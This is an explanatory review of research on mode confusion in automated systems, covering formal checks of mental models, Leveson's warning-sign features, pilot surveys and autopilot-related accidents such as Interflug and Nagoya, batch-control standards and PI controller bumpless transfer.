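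Combéfis and Pecheur cover such cases with a separate property, mode preservation, which requires that the mental model always indicate the system's actual mode. This rules out error states. Neither property guarantees the other, so a designer who cares about mode confusion has to check both and still decide which modes matter.

Their generator also produces the smallest suitable mental model, but it splits groups of states, whereas Heymann and Degani's merges them. It first groups states that have the same available commands. If the same action leads from members of one group to different groups, it splits that group, and it repeats this until no more splits are needed. For an observation, it compares only the states in which that observation can occur. To preserve modes as well, it keeps states with different modes apart.

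Combéfis and Pecheur modelled an air conditioner from its user manual. The model had 154 states and four modes: off, cooling, dehumidifying and fan only. The smallest mental model that preserved the modes and gave full control had 27 states. It omitted the fan speed, the direction of the airflow and whether the machine was actively cooling at that moment.

The user had to keep track of the target temperature because the "up" command was unavailable at the highest setting in the system model. If the analyst instead treats the button as working but having no effect at that setting, the user no longer needs to track the temperature. Both versions describe the same appliance, so the size of the smallest mental model depends partly on how the analyst describes a button that does nothing.

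### A realistic autopilot

Some systems have no full-control mental model of any size, because the same history of commands and observations can lead to states with different available commands, either immediately or after further identical steps. The generator fails on these systems, and the designer can use the sequence of events that made it fail to find the source of the problem.

*State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) applied the method to a prototype that reproduces part of the Boeing 777's autopilot. The prototype came from ADEPT, a NASA tool in which designers describe an interface with tables of variables. To handle it, the researchers added display readings to their models, so that a mental model can make an action depend on what the display currently shows.

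The full prototype has 38 tables and was too large to analyse, mainly because many of its variables can take a wide range of values. Combéfis and colleagues therefore analysed parts of it separately and simplified the numerical ranges. They reduced one part from 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions to a mental model with 25 states and 180 transitions. Even 25 states are a lot for a pilot to remember, and they describe only part of the autopilot.

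The generator failed on the table that determines the airspeed mode and produced an error trace. Combéfis and colleagues identified the failure as a potential mode confusion and traced it by hand to the responsible table entries. Unlike the altitude examples, this analysis was not meant to reproduce a known incident, so it is more like checking a new design. It does not establish that the aircraft itself has the same problem, or that a crew would encounter it in normal flying.

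### Correct displays and missed changes

In this work, a "correct" display gives users enough information to predict the machine, provided they notice every change and remember what it means. Heymann and Degani study what information the user needs and when, and leave how to present it visually to other methods. Combéfis and colleagues state that they do not model an operator who gets distracted and misses an observation. In *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis (2013) calls what the algorithms generate a "conceptual model", to distinguish it from the mental model a user actually has. He describes a conceptual model as a "perfect mental model" that users should have.

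It takes experiments to learn how often operators look at their displays, but designers can also reduce the harm from a missed change. Combéfis and Pecheur suggest that a driver could follow the transmission's automatic shifts by listening to the engine or watching a visual indicator. A driver who relies on the sound has to keep count of the shifts. If the driver misses the shift from L2 to L3, the next push of the lever will select high speed when the driver expects medium, and nothing before the push will reveal the mistake.

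If the designer adds a lamp that is lit only in L3, the driver can recover from a missed shift by looking at the lamp before pushing the lever. The lamp also distinguishes the shift into L3 from the shift into L2, so L1 and L2 can merge and the user model needs four states instead of five. The designs with and without the lamp both pass the formal check, because the check assumes that the driver notices every shift.

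## Which design features are warning signs of mode confusion?

Rushby has to write down what a pilot believes before his search can begin, and Heymann and Degani have to decide which modes the user must tell apart. A mistake in either step can hide a real confusion. *Analyzing Software Specifications for Mode Confusion Potential* (1997), by Nancy Leveson and four colleagues, instead lists six kinds of design feature that had confused operators in the past. An analyst can search a machine's specification for these features without modelling any particular user.

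### Six features that mislead operators

Miller and Potts (1999), in *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, apply the list to a flight guidance system, which calculates how an aircraft should pitch and roll to do what its pilots have selected. Its vertical modes control pitch and its lateral modes control roll. Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Leveson, apply the list to a system that manages an aircraft's descent. Both teams worked on realistic designs that no aircraft actually uses. The table combines their examples with the Strasbourg crash and the MD-88 climb:

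| Feature | What it means | Aviation example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface misinterpretation | The user misreads a display, or the machine takes an input to mean something the user did not intend | The Strasbourg crew took a rate of descent for an angle |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The machine responds differently in situations that look alike to the user | An armed lateral approach mode already steers the aircraft, but an armed vertical approach mode leaves another mode in control |
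| Indirect mode change | The machine changes mode without a command from the user | An aircraft that descends too fast levels off by itself, then resumes its descent |
| Limit on operator authority | The machine ignores or overrides a command in some states | The vertical speed button has no effect once the vertical approach mode is guiding the aircraft down |
| Unintended side effect | A command does something beyond what the user wanted | The MD-88 captain turned a wheel to change the rate of climb and also cancelled the level-off |
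| Missing feedback | The interface does not show a change or condition that the user needs to know about | The main display looks the same whether navigation or approach mode is armed, and only lights beside the buttons differ |

One design can have several of these features. In the descent example, the aircraft levels off if it is still flying faster than the speed limit 750 feet above the altitude where that limit applies. It starts down again when its speed falls three knots below the limit. The pilot sees a message about the speed limit appear and later disappear, but the mode display never changes. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest announcing "stop descent" and "begin descent". The aircraft would still change mode by itself, but the pilot would have a better chance of noticing.

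Later papers list the same six categories but word the first one differently. Rodriguez and colleagues call it "ambiguous interfaces". In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues describe it as inputs that the machine interprets differently in different modes. Taken literally, that description applies to every machine that has modes, so a computer search needs a narrower rule.

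### Turning a pattern into a rule

Butler, Miller and colleagues wrote such rules in 1998 for the flight guidance system that Miller and Potts describe more fully. Their model is a function, next_state(s, e), which gives the state that follows when event e happens in state s. They listed the events that count as crew inputs, and defined a mode change as any difference in mode between s and next_state(s, e). The absence of indirect mode changes then becomes a rule for every valid state s and every event e:

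if e is not a crew input, then the modes in next_state(s, e) = the modes in s.

They already knew this rule was false when they gave it to PVS, a theorem prover. PVS works by logical deduction, whereas a model checker visits states one by one. PVS splits an attempted proof into cases, and each case it cannot prove describes a situation in which the rule may fail. One such case involved the flight director, which shows pilots the active modes and steering cues. If the aircraft exceeds its maximum speed while the flight director is off, the system turns the flight director on and selects two modes without crew input.

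A similar rule finds ignored commands. It requires every crew input to change a mode, and its exceptions are the inputs that change nothing.

Miller and Potts ran both searches on a model with 14 events, four lateral modes and three vertical modes. They found three indirect mode changes and seven ignored inputs. They then added these known exceptions to each rule and used PVS to look for others. PVS took a little over a minute to prove that there were no other ignored inputs. Engineers can rerun these proofs whenever they change the design to see right away whether they have introduced a new exception.

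Some of the flagged cases are clearly harmless. One of the three indirect mode changes happens when the navigation mode has been armed for a minimum time, which only makes it ready to lock on to a signal. Miller and Potts think this probably shouldn't count as a mode change. The list of ignored inputs includes engaging the autopilot, although this lets the autopilot start moving the aircraft's control surfaces. Their definition of a mode change covers the flight director and the lateral and vertical modes, but not the autopilot. The list also includes turning the pitch wheel in pitch mode, although this changes the angle at which the aircraft flies.

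Other flagged features may be confusing but exist for good reasons. The flight director button normally turns the whole display off. When the autopilot is engaged, the button hides only the steering cues and leaves the modes visible, because US regulations require that the crew can see them. Miller and Potts therefore recommend that designers, pilots and human factors experts review each case individually.

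Inconsistent behaviour was harder to express as a rule. Butler and colleagues expect that defining it precisely will take a long time, so they checked narrow examples, confirming for instance that the heading button always switches its mode on and off. Miller and Potts had built an animated diagram of the modes and connected it to a mock-up of the cockpit. The diagram made the difference between the two approach modes obvious, although engineers had missed it in several inspections of the written specification.

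The PVS model left out the complex vertical navigation modes of modern aircraft, which Miller and Potts describe as one of the main sources of mode confusion. It also omitted the control laws, the calculations that turn an active mode into pitch and roll commands. The control laws mattered in the crash of an Airbus A330 during a test flight at Toulouse in 1994. The aircraft unexpectedly entered an altitude acquisition mode, the only mode without protection against extreme pitch. Searching the mode logic alone could have revealed the unexpected mode change, but not the missing protection.

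According to Byrnes and Sturton, whose study is described below, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) later compiled an exhaustive list of possible design flaws in a flight guidance system. Joshi's team used a proof checker that still needed human guidance.

### Checking a standard for cruise control

In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness* (2020), Byrnes and Sturton automated the search and applied it to an international standard for adaptive cruise control. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver chose, but slows down to keep its distance from a car in front. Their model has seven modes. In "speed control" the car holds the chosen speed, in "following" it matches the car ahead, in "override" the driver is pressing the gas pedal, and in "hold" the car has stopped behind another. The other three are off, standby and error.

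Byrnes and Sturton left out two of Leveson's categories, unintended side effects and missing feedback, because these concern the interface or parts of the system other than its modes. They replaced interface misinterpretation with a check for nondeterminism, meaning that the same situation can lead to more than one next mode.

Three of Byrnes and Sturton's four rules compare two copies of the cruise control, whereas Rushby compared a machine with a mental model. If two copies look the same to the driver and receive the same input but enter different modes, the driver cannot predict which mode comes next.

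| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Judged dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Two copies enter the same next mode if they match in mode, driver input, surroundings and all internal values | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | They also do so if the only internal value that matches is the car's speed, which the driver can see | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | They do so whenever the driver gives the same input in the same mode, whatever else differs | 8 | 8 |
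| Direct mode changes only | The mode never changes unless the driver does something | 24 | 18 |

Byrnes and Sturton count each violation once, even if it breaks several of these rules. To find them all, they added each violation to a list of exceptions and ran the search again until nothing new appeared. They traced the 116 violations to seven ambiguities in the standard. For example, the standard does not specify whether the cruise control should start following the car ahead or go to standby if that car slows down just as the driver presses the cancel button.

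Many of these violations therefore concern the standard, not any particular car. Each manufacturer has to decide how to fill the gaps in the standard. Its cars may then behave predictably, but drivers who switch between makes could still be surprised.

Filling a gap doesn't always remove the problem. The standard doesn't specify which mode the car should enter when the driver releases the gas pedal after an override. Byrnes and Sturton suggest the mode that was active before. This would make the transition deterministic but break their rule on consistent behaviour, because the next mode would depend on a stored value that the driver cannot see. To fix that, the designer would also have to display the earlier mode.

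Drivers buy adaptive cruise control mainly so that it will switch between holding a speed and following another car without being told, but the rule against indirect mode changes flags this switching as a warning sign. Byrnes and Sturton suggest that the interface should make the mode change clear, and don't propose removing it.

Byrnes and Sturton separated serious violations from minor ones by modelling the driver's car between two others in eight traffic scenarios. In their model, a confused driver first does what would be right in the mode they believe is active, then corrects the mistake 1.5 seconds later. A violation is dangerous if, under some starting conditions, this driver crashes but a driver who knew the mode would not. They found 62 dangerous violations, but the cars start only 4.5 metres apart, about one car length, and can travel at up to 40 metres per second. At more normal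 distances, fewer of the violations might lead to a crash.

The pattern search finds indirect mode changes from the specification alone, but this ranking also requires assumptions about how users behave. To work out whether a mode change could hurt anyone, Byrnes and Sturton had to specify what a driver would do in each mode and scenario.

### From symptoms to causes

Leveson's group came to a similar conclusion. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the earlier study of the MD-88 had convinced the group that a software specification was not enough to identify such errors, so they added a simple model of how the operator expects the software to behave. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (2023), Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, including Leveson, trace mode confusion to inaccurate mental models that lead operators to take the wrong action.

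Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, regard Leveson's categories as a classification by symptom and offer one by cause. It follows from their definition of mode confusion, which they state in CSP, a mathematical notation for the sequences of events that a system can go through. Such a sequence is called a trace. A "failure" is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform next. There is no mode confusion if

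- traces(machine as perceived) ⊆ traces(mental model)
- failures(machine as perceived) ⊆ failures(mental model)

where both sides include only what matters for safety. In words, the machine does nothing that the user has ruled out and refuses nothing that the user is counting on. After dialling a number, for instance, a caller expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone. Neither will confuse a caller who doesn't know which to expect, but silence will.

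The definition helps explain when an indirect mode change is harmful. Users who expect such changes can cope with them if they soon find out which mode is active. When the flight director turns itself on, the crew can see the result immediately, but in the descent example, the mode display never shows them which mode is active.

In a later version of their work, Bredereke and Lankenau distinguish four causes of mode confusion:

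- The user has incorrect knowledge of the machine or its surroundings.
- The user knows the machine but leaves out something important when simplifying that knowledge for the task.
- The user fails to see, hear or notice an event.
- The user has a correct model but loses track of it, for example through a memory lapse.

The fourth cause, which the 2002 paper did not include, fits Degani's lapse on the exit ramp.

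Bredereke and Lankenau tested their approach on a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles automatically. Lankenau, who had driven it extensively, wrote down his mental model of it, and a model checker compared this model with a specification taken from the wheelchair's software. The researchers found three mode confusions, one of them while they were still writing the models. When the wheelchair turns, its rear swings outwards and may come close to an obstacle behind the driver. The wheelchair then switches to its avoidance mode for no reason the driver can see. A pattern search would have flagged this as an indirect mode change, but it would not have detected that the driver is looking the other way.

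A pattern search would probably have missed another of the three. The driver can turn the wheels while the wheelchair is standing still, and may need to do so to get around a nearby obstacle. Lankenau believed that the wheels straightened whenever the wheelchair stopped, and that he could not turn them until it moved again. The wheelchair was just responding to the joystick, so there was no suspicious feature to find.

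The remaining confusion arose because the driver feels the joystick move before feeling the wheelchair respond. Bredereke and Lankenau did not consider it serious at the wheelchair's top speed of about 6 kilometres per hour. They resolved the mistake about the wheels by correcting Lankenau's mental model rather than changing the wheelchair. After they resolved all three problems, the model checker searched about 100,000 states and found no further mode confusion. That result applies only to Lankenau, and only while his mental model stays the same.

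## How often, and when, do pilots lose track of the automation?

The automation surprises a typical airline pilot about three times a year, usually without consequences. This estimate comes from a survey of 200 Dutch pilots with a median of 7,500 flying hours. *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017) reported the survey, and *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) analysed it further. The pilots described the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" In about 90% of these cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. About once every three years, each pilot can expect a surprise serious enough to report.

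These figures cover only the surprises that pilots noticed and remembered. A pilot who was wrong about the mode but never needed to act on that belief would have had nothing to report. The survey could also have overestimated how often surprises happen, because pilots who had one to report may have been more willing to take part. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that voluntary participation may have biased the result.

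For an older American survey, published in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) sent questionnaires to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. The aircraft's flight management system is a computer that can follow a programmed route and control the climb and descent. Of the 135 pilots who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Among the 19 who had previously flown another aircraft with a computerised cockpit, the figures were 42% and 11%. Only 15% of the pilots replied, so the percentages may not hold for the whole airline. The respondents also described specific incidents in detail, which gives a better idea of what the surprises are like.

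### When the surprises happen

Sarter and Woods received 28 reports of indirect mode changes. Most often, the pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that took the aircraft outside its target speed range. The automation then switched to a different mode to protect the speed, which could sharply change the rate of climb or descent.

In other cases, a value the crew had entered much earlier caused the surprise. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did so without changing the planned altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the computer should have started the descent, the aircraft stayed level and began to slow down. By the time they worked out why, their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. They started the descent themselves, and the computer then flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet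 per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

Some of the reports had little to do with modes. In 54 of them, the computer rejected what the pilot typed, usually because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. The same entry could work in one aircraft and fail in the next, and the error message did not give the required format. This often happened when pilots were short of time, and it sometimes contributed to their missing an assigned altitude.

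Sarter and Woods also observed ten crews who were learning to fly the 737-300, over 15 simulator sessions. The crews mastered the routine tasks within the first few sessions. Later, they had trouble with unusual situations and indirect mode changes, much like the experienced pilots in the survey.

Sarter and Woods found that pilots had difficulty more often when moving between levels of automation than when switching from automatic to manual flight, which discussions of automation tend to focus on. For instance, a pilot might leave the programmed descent for a simpler automatic mode to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and then want to go back to the program. In about eleven of the survey reports, pilots were unsure whether the aircraft would then return to its planned path. Pilots have to make these switches mostly during climbs and descents, when they are already busy.

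### Testing what pilots know

Sarter and Woods then designed an experiment around the problems pilots had reported. Twenty pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen were experienced, with an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were just finishing their training. An instructor sat in the other seat and also acted as air traffic control. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilots what the automation would do next or how they would handle a particular event.

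Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse on questions about less common situations:

| Question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon a take-off at 40 knots? | 4 immediately gave a complete procedure |
| Which throttle modes will the display show during take-off? | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
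| At what height does the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, become available? | 5 knew the height |
| How would you leave the approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft down to the runway? | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

The take-off question involves a mode that lasts only a few seconds. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the throttle levers forward to take-off power. A pilot who pulls them back to stop the aircraft must also disconnect the automatic throttle, or the levers will move forward again. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen pilots described the procedure without mentioning the need to disconnect the automatic throttle.

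When the researchers asked those 16 directly whether they would disconnect the automatic throttle, three realised they had left that step out. Two others weren't sure and suggested holding the levers back by hand as a precaution. Sarter and Woods conclude that 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand how the automatic throttle behaves during take-off. The three who had realised their omission knew the relevant fact but didn't think of it when they needed it, which psychologists call inert knowledge. One of the four pilots who gave the right answer didn't know the reason for the step and thought it was just standard procedure.

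The question about leaving the approach mode matters because air traffic control may suddenly tell a descending crew to turn away from other traffic. Six pilots thought they could leave the mode by pressing its button again, which has no effect at that stage. Five thought they could choose a different vertical mode, which doesn't work either. One crew in the earlier survey had faced this situation in flight. They tried two other modes, neither of which engaged, and finally switched off all the automatic flight systems.

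Many participants had not known about these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots get by with a few familiar methods and rarely encounter the situations that would expose what they are missing. If so, surveys will underestimate the problem, since pilots can't report a misunderstanding they are unaware of.

The experiment doesn't show how often these problems cause trouble on real flights. The participants were 20 volunteers flying one type of aircraft, and the researchers had filled an hour with situations that a pilot might not meet for years. In the take-off question, the pilots also had to describe what they would do rather than do it. Some argued that they would have felt the levers moving and held them back. Sarter and Woods doubt this, because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move has no reason to hold on to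 them.

### Mode changes that pilots miss

Pilots can also know exactly what a mode does but not notice that it has become active. In modern cockpits, the current modes appear as short labels on the main flight display. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40% of mode changes even though the display had highlighted them.

Sarter and Woods saw something similar in their simulator. During the final descent, at about 3,000 feet, they switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft to the runway. The indicator for that signal disappeared from the main display, along with the bars that show the pilot how to steer. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. The researchers did not measure the delays precisely. They concluded that removing something from a display, the kind of cue the MD-88 captain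 had to rely on, is a poor way to signal a problem.

In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study that used cameras to record where 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude far more than the mode labels. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite this study as evidence that a pilot can look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. They add that pilots can be aware of information they haven't looked at. For example, a pilot might infer the mode from hearing the engines speed up. Eye-tracking can therefore show that a pilot never looked at a label, but not what the pilot believed.

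Many airlines ask pilots to announce each mode change aloud so that both pilots know about it. An eye-tracking study by Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) found that crews relied little on the mode labels and kept track of the autopilot in various other ways. Even when a pilot announces a change, it may not help. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes a Boeing 747 that was landing in Tahiti in 1993 when its automation started a go-around by itself. The pilot who was not flying read out the new mode but did not comment on it or work out what it meant.

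The other pilot felt the throttle levers pushing forward and held them back by hand. He tried to disconnect the automatic throttle but couldn't find the button, and he didn't clearly tell the captain what was wrong. About two seconds before touchdown, one lever slipped out of his hand and its engine went to full power. The aircraft left the runway and ended up in the lagoon, but no one was injured. The pilot had physically resisted the automatic throttle for the whole final approach, even though the display had shown its mode correctly and the captain had just read it aloud.

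A second pilot is also a limited safeguard. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017) reports that when the autopilot is on, both pilots shift their gaze in the same way, so they tend to neglect the same instruments. In the Dutch survey, respondents said they had discovered the surprise themselves in 89% of cases, compared with 7% for an alerting system and only 5% for the other pilot. These figures may partly reflect biased memory, since it is more pleasant to recall catching a problem than having a colleague point it out.

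### The Interflug flight to Moscow

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow on autopilot with 109 people on board. According to a user-contributed summary on the Aviation Safety Network, the aircraft was at 1,550 feet when controllers told the crew to abandon the landing. The autopilot went into go-around mode and the aircraft began to climb. The captain thought the nose was rising too steeply, so he pushed the control column forward.

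Two parts of the tail control whether the nose goes up or down. The control column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot can also tilt the stabiliser, the whole front section of the tailplane. The BEA explains that when the captain pushed the nose down with the elevators, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser the other way to maintain its climb. The elevators reached 14 degrees nose-down and the stabiliser 12 degrees nose-up. For a while these roughly cancelled out, so the captain could not easily tell how far the stabiliser had moved.

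On many airliners, pushing hard enough on the column disconnects the autopilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1994), wrote to aviation regulators about the closely related A300, on which the effect depended on the mode and the altitude:

| Situation | What happens when the pilot pushes hard on the column |
|---|---|
| Autopilot off | The elevators lower the nose |
| Autopilot on, above 1,500 feet | The autopilot disconnects at a force of about 33 pounds |
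| Autopilot on in landing or go-around mode, below 1,500 feet | The autopilot stays on and may tilt the stabiliser against the pilot |

As an exception, pilots could also use the column to help the autopilot line up smoothly with the approach path in landing mode. So the same push on the column could take control from the autopilot, help it or work against it.

When the aircraft reached the altitude set for the go-around, the Interflug autopilot changed to a mode in which the captain's push was enough to disconnect it. He now had full manual control, but the stabiliser was tilted strongly upwards. The engines were at go-around power, which raised the nose further, and the elevators could not counteract both.

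The aircraft pitched up, lost speed and stalled, then dropped and recovered with a force of 2.5 g. The BEA counts three such stalls. The Aviation Safety Network, in an unofficial account, counts four and reports that the nose reached 88 degrees, almost vertical, while the speed fell to 30 knots. The crew regained control by reducing engine power, corrected the stabiliser only later, and landed safely.

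The NTSB found that the crew apparently did not realise they were opposing the autopilot, and that they were still unaware of the stabiliser's position after the first climb. Its letter describes several missing cues on the A300. The cockpit made a distinctive "whooler" sound when a pilot adjusted the stabiliser by hand, but not when the autopilot adjusted it. There was also no warning light for a stabiliser badly out of position. Pilots could disconnect the autopilot with the trim switches on the control wheel in most modes, but these switches did nothing in landing and go-around modes.

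The crew had been told to go around, so the climb should not have surprised them. They misunderstood what the control column did in that mode. They may then have missed the disconnection as well, but even a loud announcement that they were in control would not have told them where the stabiliser was. The shop owner's banner had the same limitation.

### Not knowing and not noticing

A similar conflict killed 264 people at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994. The first officer of an Airbus A300 accidentally triggered the go-around mode while flying the approach by hand. The captain noticed at once and told him. According to the NTSB, the first officer then probably disconnected the automatic throttle, which would not have cancelled the go-around. The crew switched on the autopilot, which began to follow the go-around mode. The first officer pushed against it on the captain's instructions, and within about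 20 seconds the stabiliser had reached its limit. When the captain gave up on the landing and added power, the nose rose to 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled.

This crew had noticed the first mode change, so a more prominent label might not have saved them. Japan's Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the mode change or how to override the autopilot. It also listed the lack of a direct warning about the stabiliser among the causes. The two findings call for different remedies. Pilots who have never learned how a mode behaves need better training or a more predictable mode, while those who know how it behaves but miss the change need a signal that reaches them when they are focused on something else.

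It is hard to tell from the surveys which problem is more common. De Boer and Dekker compare one theory, in which pilots trust the automation too much and stop monitoring it closely, with another, in which they misinterpret what they see until the mismatch becomes obvious. They argue that their data support the second. For example, 59% of the pilots who described a surprise said it had not reduced their trust in the automation at all, and relatively few blamed the surprise on excessive trust.

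De Boer and Dekker's evidence about what caused the surprises is less clear than it looks. Pilots blamed a system malfunction for 63% of the surprises, more than any other cause. De Boer and Dekker assume that most of these pilots had misunderstood a working system, because aircraft systems are so reliable. This is plausible, but it can't be checked from the survey. Pilots may also be more willing to blame the machine than to admit that they weren't paying attention. De Boer and Dekker also report that excessive trust accounted for 12% of the answers. That is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots named, whereas the 63% can only be a share of the 180 surprises. Measured the same way, excessive trust played a part in 21% of the surprises.

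An experimenter can separate the two problems by asking pilots about the mode after they have missed a change. Sarter and Woods did something similar when they followed up on the incomplete take-off procedures. Accident investigators often have only recordings, which may not show whether a silent pilot was ignorant or distracted.

Sarter and Woods recommend that pilots who don't know a mode keep training after they start flying the aircraft, with practice in unusual situations. They found that existing courses mostly taught "recipes" for standard tasks. Kathy Abbott of NASA, who co-chaired an official study of cockpit automation, told the journalist Learmount that most pilots report learning to handle the automation on the job, and that it takes about a year to become competent. A year of ordinary flights may not include an abandoned landing in which the autopilot does something the pilot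 doesn't want.

After Nagoya, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked its inspectors to make sure that A300 and A310 pilots received immediate and recurrent training on the danger of pushing against the autopilot. *Recurrent Training on the Hazard of Attempting to Counter Autopilot Commands* (1995) also covers the correct response, disconnecting the autopilot with its button or through the mode control panel. This training would help a pilot who thinks the autopilot is already off and the controls are just unusually heavy less than it would help one who knows the autopilot is on.

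The BEA found seven accidents and incidents between 1989 and 1994 in which a pilot worked against the automation, often without realising it. It recommended that the automation either disconnect when this happens or give the crew a clear message. A message would help pilots who hadn't noticed the conflict, provided they knew how to end it. Disconnection could also help pilots who didn't know how to end it, since they would get what they were trying to achieve even if they had misunderstood the mode.

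Airbus had offered a software change of this kind ten months before the Nagoya crash. With the change, a force of about 33 pounds on the control column would disconnect the autopilot in landing and go-around modes too, if the aircraft was above 400 feet. The NTSB thought the crash would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the first officer pushed the column. But it was still concerned that below 400 feet the stabiliser would have enough time to reach its limit before the aircraft landed.

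The timing of the disconnection matters as much as the disconnection itself. At Moscow, the autopilot disconnected only after moving the stabiliser against the captain's inputs for several seconds. If it had disconnected at his first push, he would have had a normally balanced aircraft to fly.

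## What happens when people take over a plant or a car in mid-operation?

When the Interflug captain regained full control, he also took over a stabiliser that the autopilot had been moving against him. Chemical plant operators face a similar problem when they take over a half-finished batch, because valves may be open and a vessel may still be heating. Their industry has standard terms for describing an interrupted process and a technique for returning control to the automation smoothly.

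### Who decides, and what is happening

ISA-88 is a standard for plants that make products such as medicines or paint in batches, each following a recipe. Its international version is IEC 61512. The standard describes a procedure by its state, such as running or held, and separately by its mode. The 1997 edition, which the Slovenian standards institute reissued as SIST (2001), defines a mode as the way a procedure moves between steps, or as the access that people and other controls have to the equipment. A procedure can be in one of three modes:

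| Mode | Who starts the next step | What the operator may do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The control system, once the conditions for the step are met | Pause the procedure |
| Semi-automatic | The operator, once the conditions are met | Pause or redirect the procedure |
| Manual | The operator, in any order | Pause the procedure or force a step |

An operator who switches a batch from automatic to manual changes who chooses the next step, but not necessarily the state. A procedure that was running may still be running, and a pump it started may still be pumping. The shop owner's banner reported the mode but not the state. The second edition of IEC's *Batch control* (2026) still treats modes and states under separate headings.

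ISA-88 uses "mode" more narrowly than researchers who study mode confusion do. What ISA-88 calls states are also modes in the researchers' sense, because the same command can have different effects in different states. According to the documentation for a current batch-control product from Sepasoft, "restart" works on a held procedure but does nothing to a paused one, and "resume" does the reverse. An operator looking at a motionless machine therefore needs to know whether it is held or paused.

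The standard also distinguishes between "holding" and "held". Suppose an operator presses "hold" while a reactor is receiving an ingredient that gives off heat as it reacts. Stopping everything at once could be dangerous, because the ingredient already in the vessel would keep reacting without cooling. The control system may instead close the feed valve, increase the cooling and keep the stirrer turning until the temperature is steady. The procedure is "holding" during these steps and becomes "held" only when they are complete. If the display changed to "held" as soon as the operator pressed the button, someone might open the vessel while the valve was still closing.

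Stopping and aborting differ from stopped and aborted in the same way. Stopping is an orderly shutdown, while aborting is faster and may leave the equipment less tidy. In Sepasoft's table, a procedure that is holding accepts only "stop" and "abort", so an operator who presses "hold" by mistake has to wait until the procedure is held before restarting it.

Even a "held" machine may move. PackML applies the ideas of ISA-88 to packaging machines, and the OPC Foundation's *6.3.8 PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* describes its states. A held machine makes no product, but it may keep cycling empty. It leaves the held state when an operator gives the "unhold" command or when the internal problem that stopped it clears. In Sepasoft's table, by contrast, a held procedure waits for a command. A technician who learned what "held" means on one system could therefore misjudge what the other will do.

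PackML also has a suspended state, for a machine that stops because of a problem elsewhere on the line, such as a blockage downstream. When the blockage clears, the machine typically restarts without an operator. This is an indirect mode change, and a person may trigger it by clearing the blockage by hand. The OPC Foundation's *4.2.4 Standard Modes* notes that the suspended state doesn't exist in maintenance mode, so changing the mode also changes which states the machine can enter.

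What an operator can do also depends on when they take over. The OPC Foundation lists several transitions missing from the 2015 PackML specification, including one from starting to holding. Under that specification, an operator could hold a machine that was already producing but not one that was still starting up. People who take over at an arbitrary moment are most likely to run into such gaps.

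### Handing control back without a jolt

Many controllers in a plant regulate a single quantity, such as the temperature of a tank. A common type, the PI controller, calculates its output from the error, which is the difference between the target and the measured value:

output = K × error + I

The first term responds to the current error. The second, I, is a running total of past errors, and it is what lets the controller hold the target exactly. Åström and Hägglund (2006), in *Implementation*, give a simple rule for updating it on a computer:

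new I = old I + (K × h / T) × error

Here h is the time between updates, and T sets how quickly the total builds up.

For example, suppose a tank has a target of 80°C, K is 2, h is one minute and T is ten minutes. Each degree of error then adds 0.2 to I every minute. The tank is at 80°C with the heating valve 40% open, so the error is zero and I is 40. An operator switches to manual and turns the valve down to 30%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the temperature drops to 75°C immediately and stays there for 20 minutes.

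If the controller goes on updating I during this time, the error of 5 degrees adds 1 every minute:

| Minutes in manual | Actual valve position | I without tracking | Calculated output without tracking | I with tracking | Calculated output with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 40 | 50% | 20 | 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 50 | 60% | 20 | 30% |
| 20 | 30% | 60 | 70% | 20 | 30% |

When the operator switches back to automatic after 20 minutes, the valve jumps from 30% to 70% because the controller has built up a response to an error that the operator caused on purpose. If the operator stayed in manual for 40 minutes, the valve would jump to 90%, although the tank and the valve would look the same before the switch.

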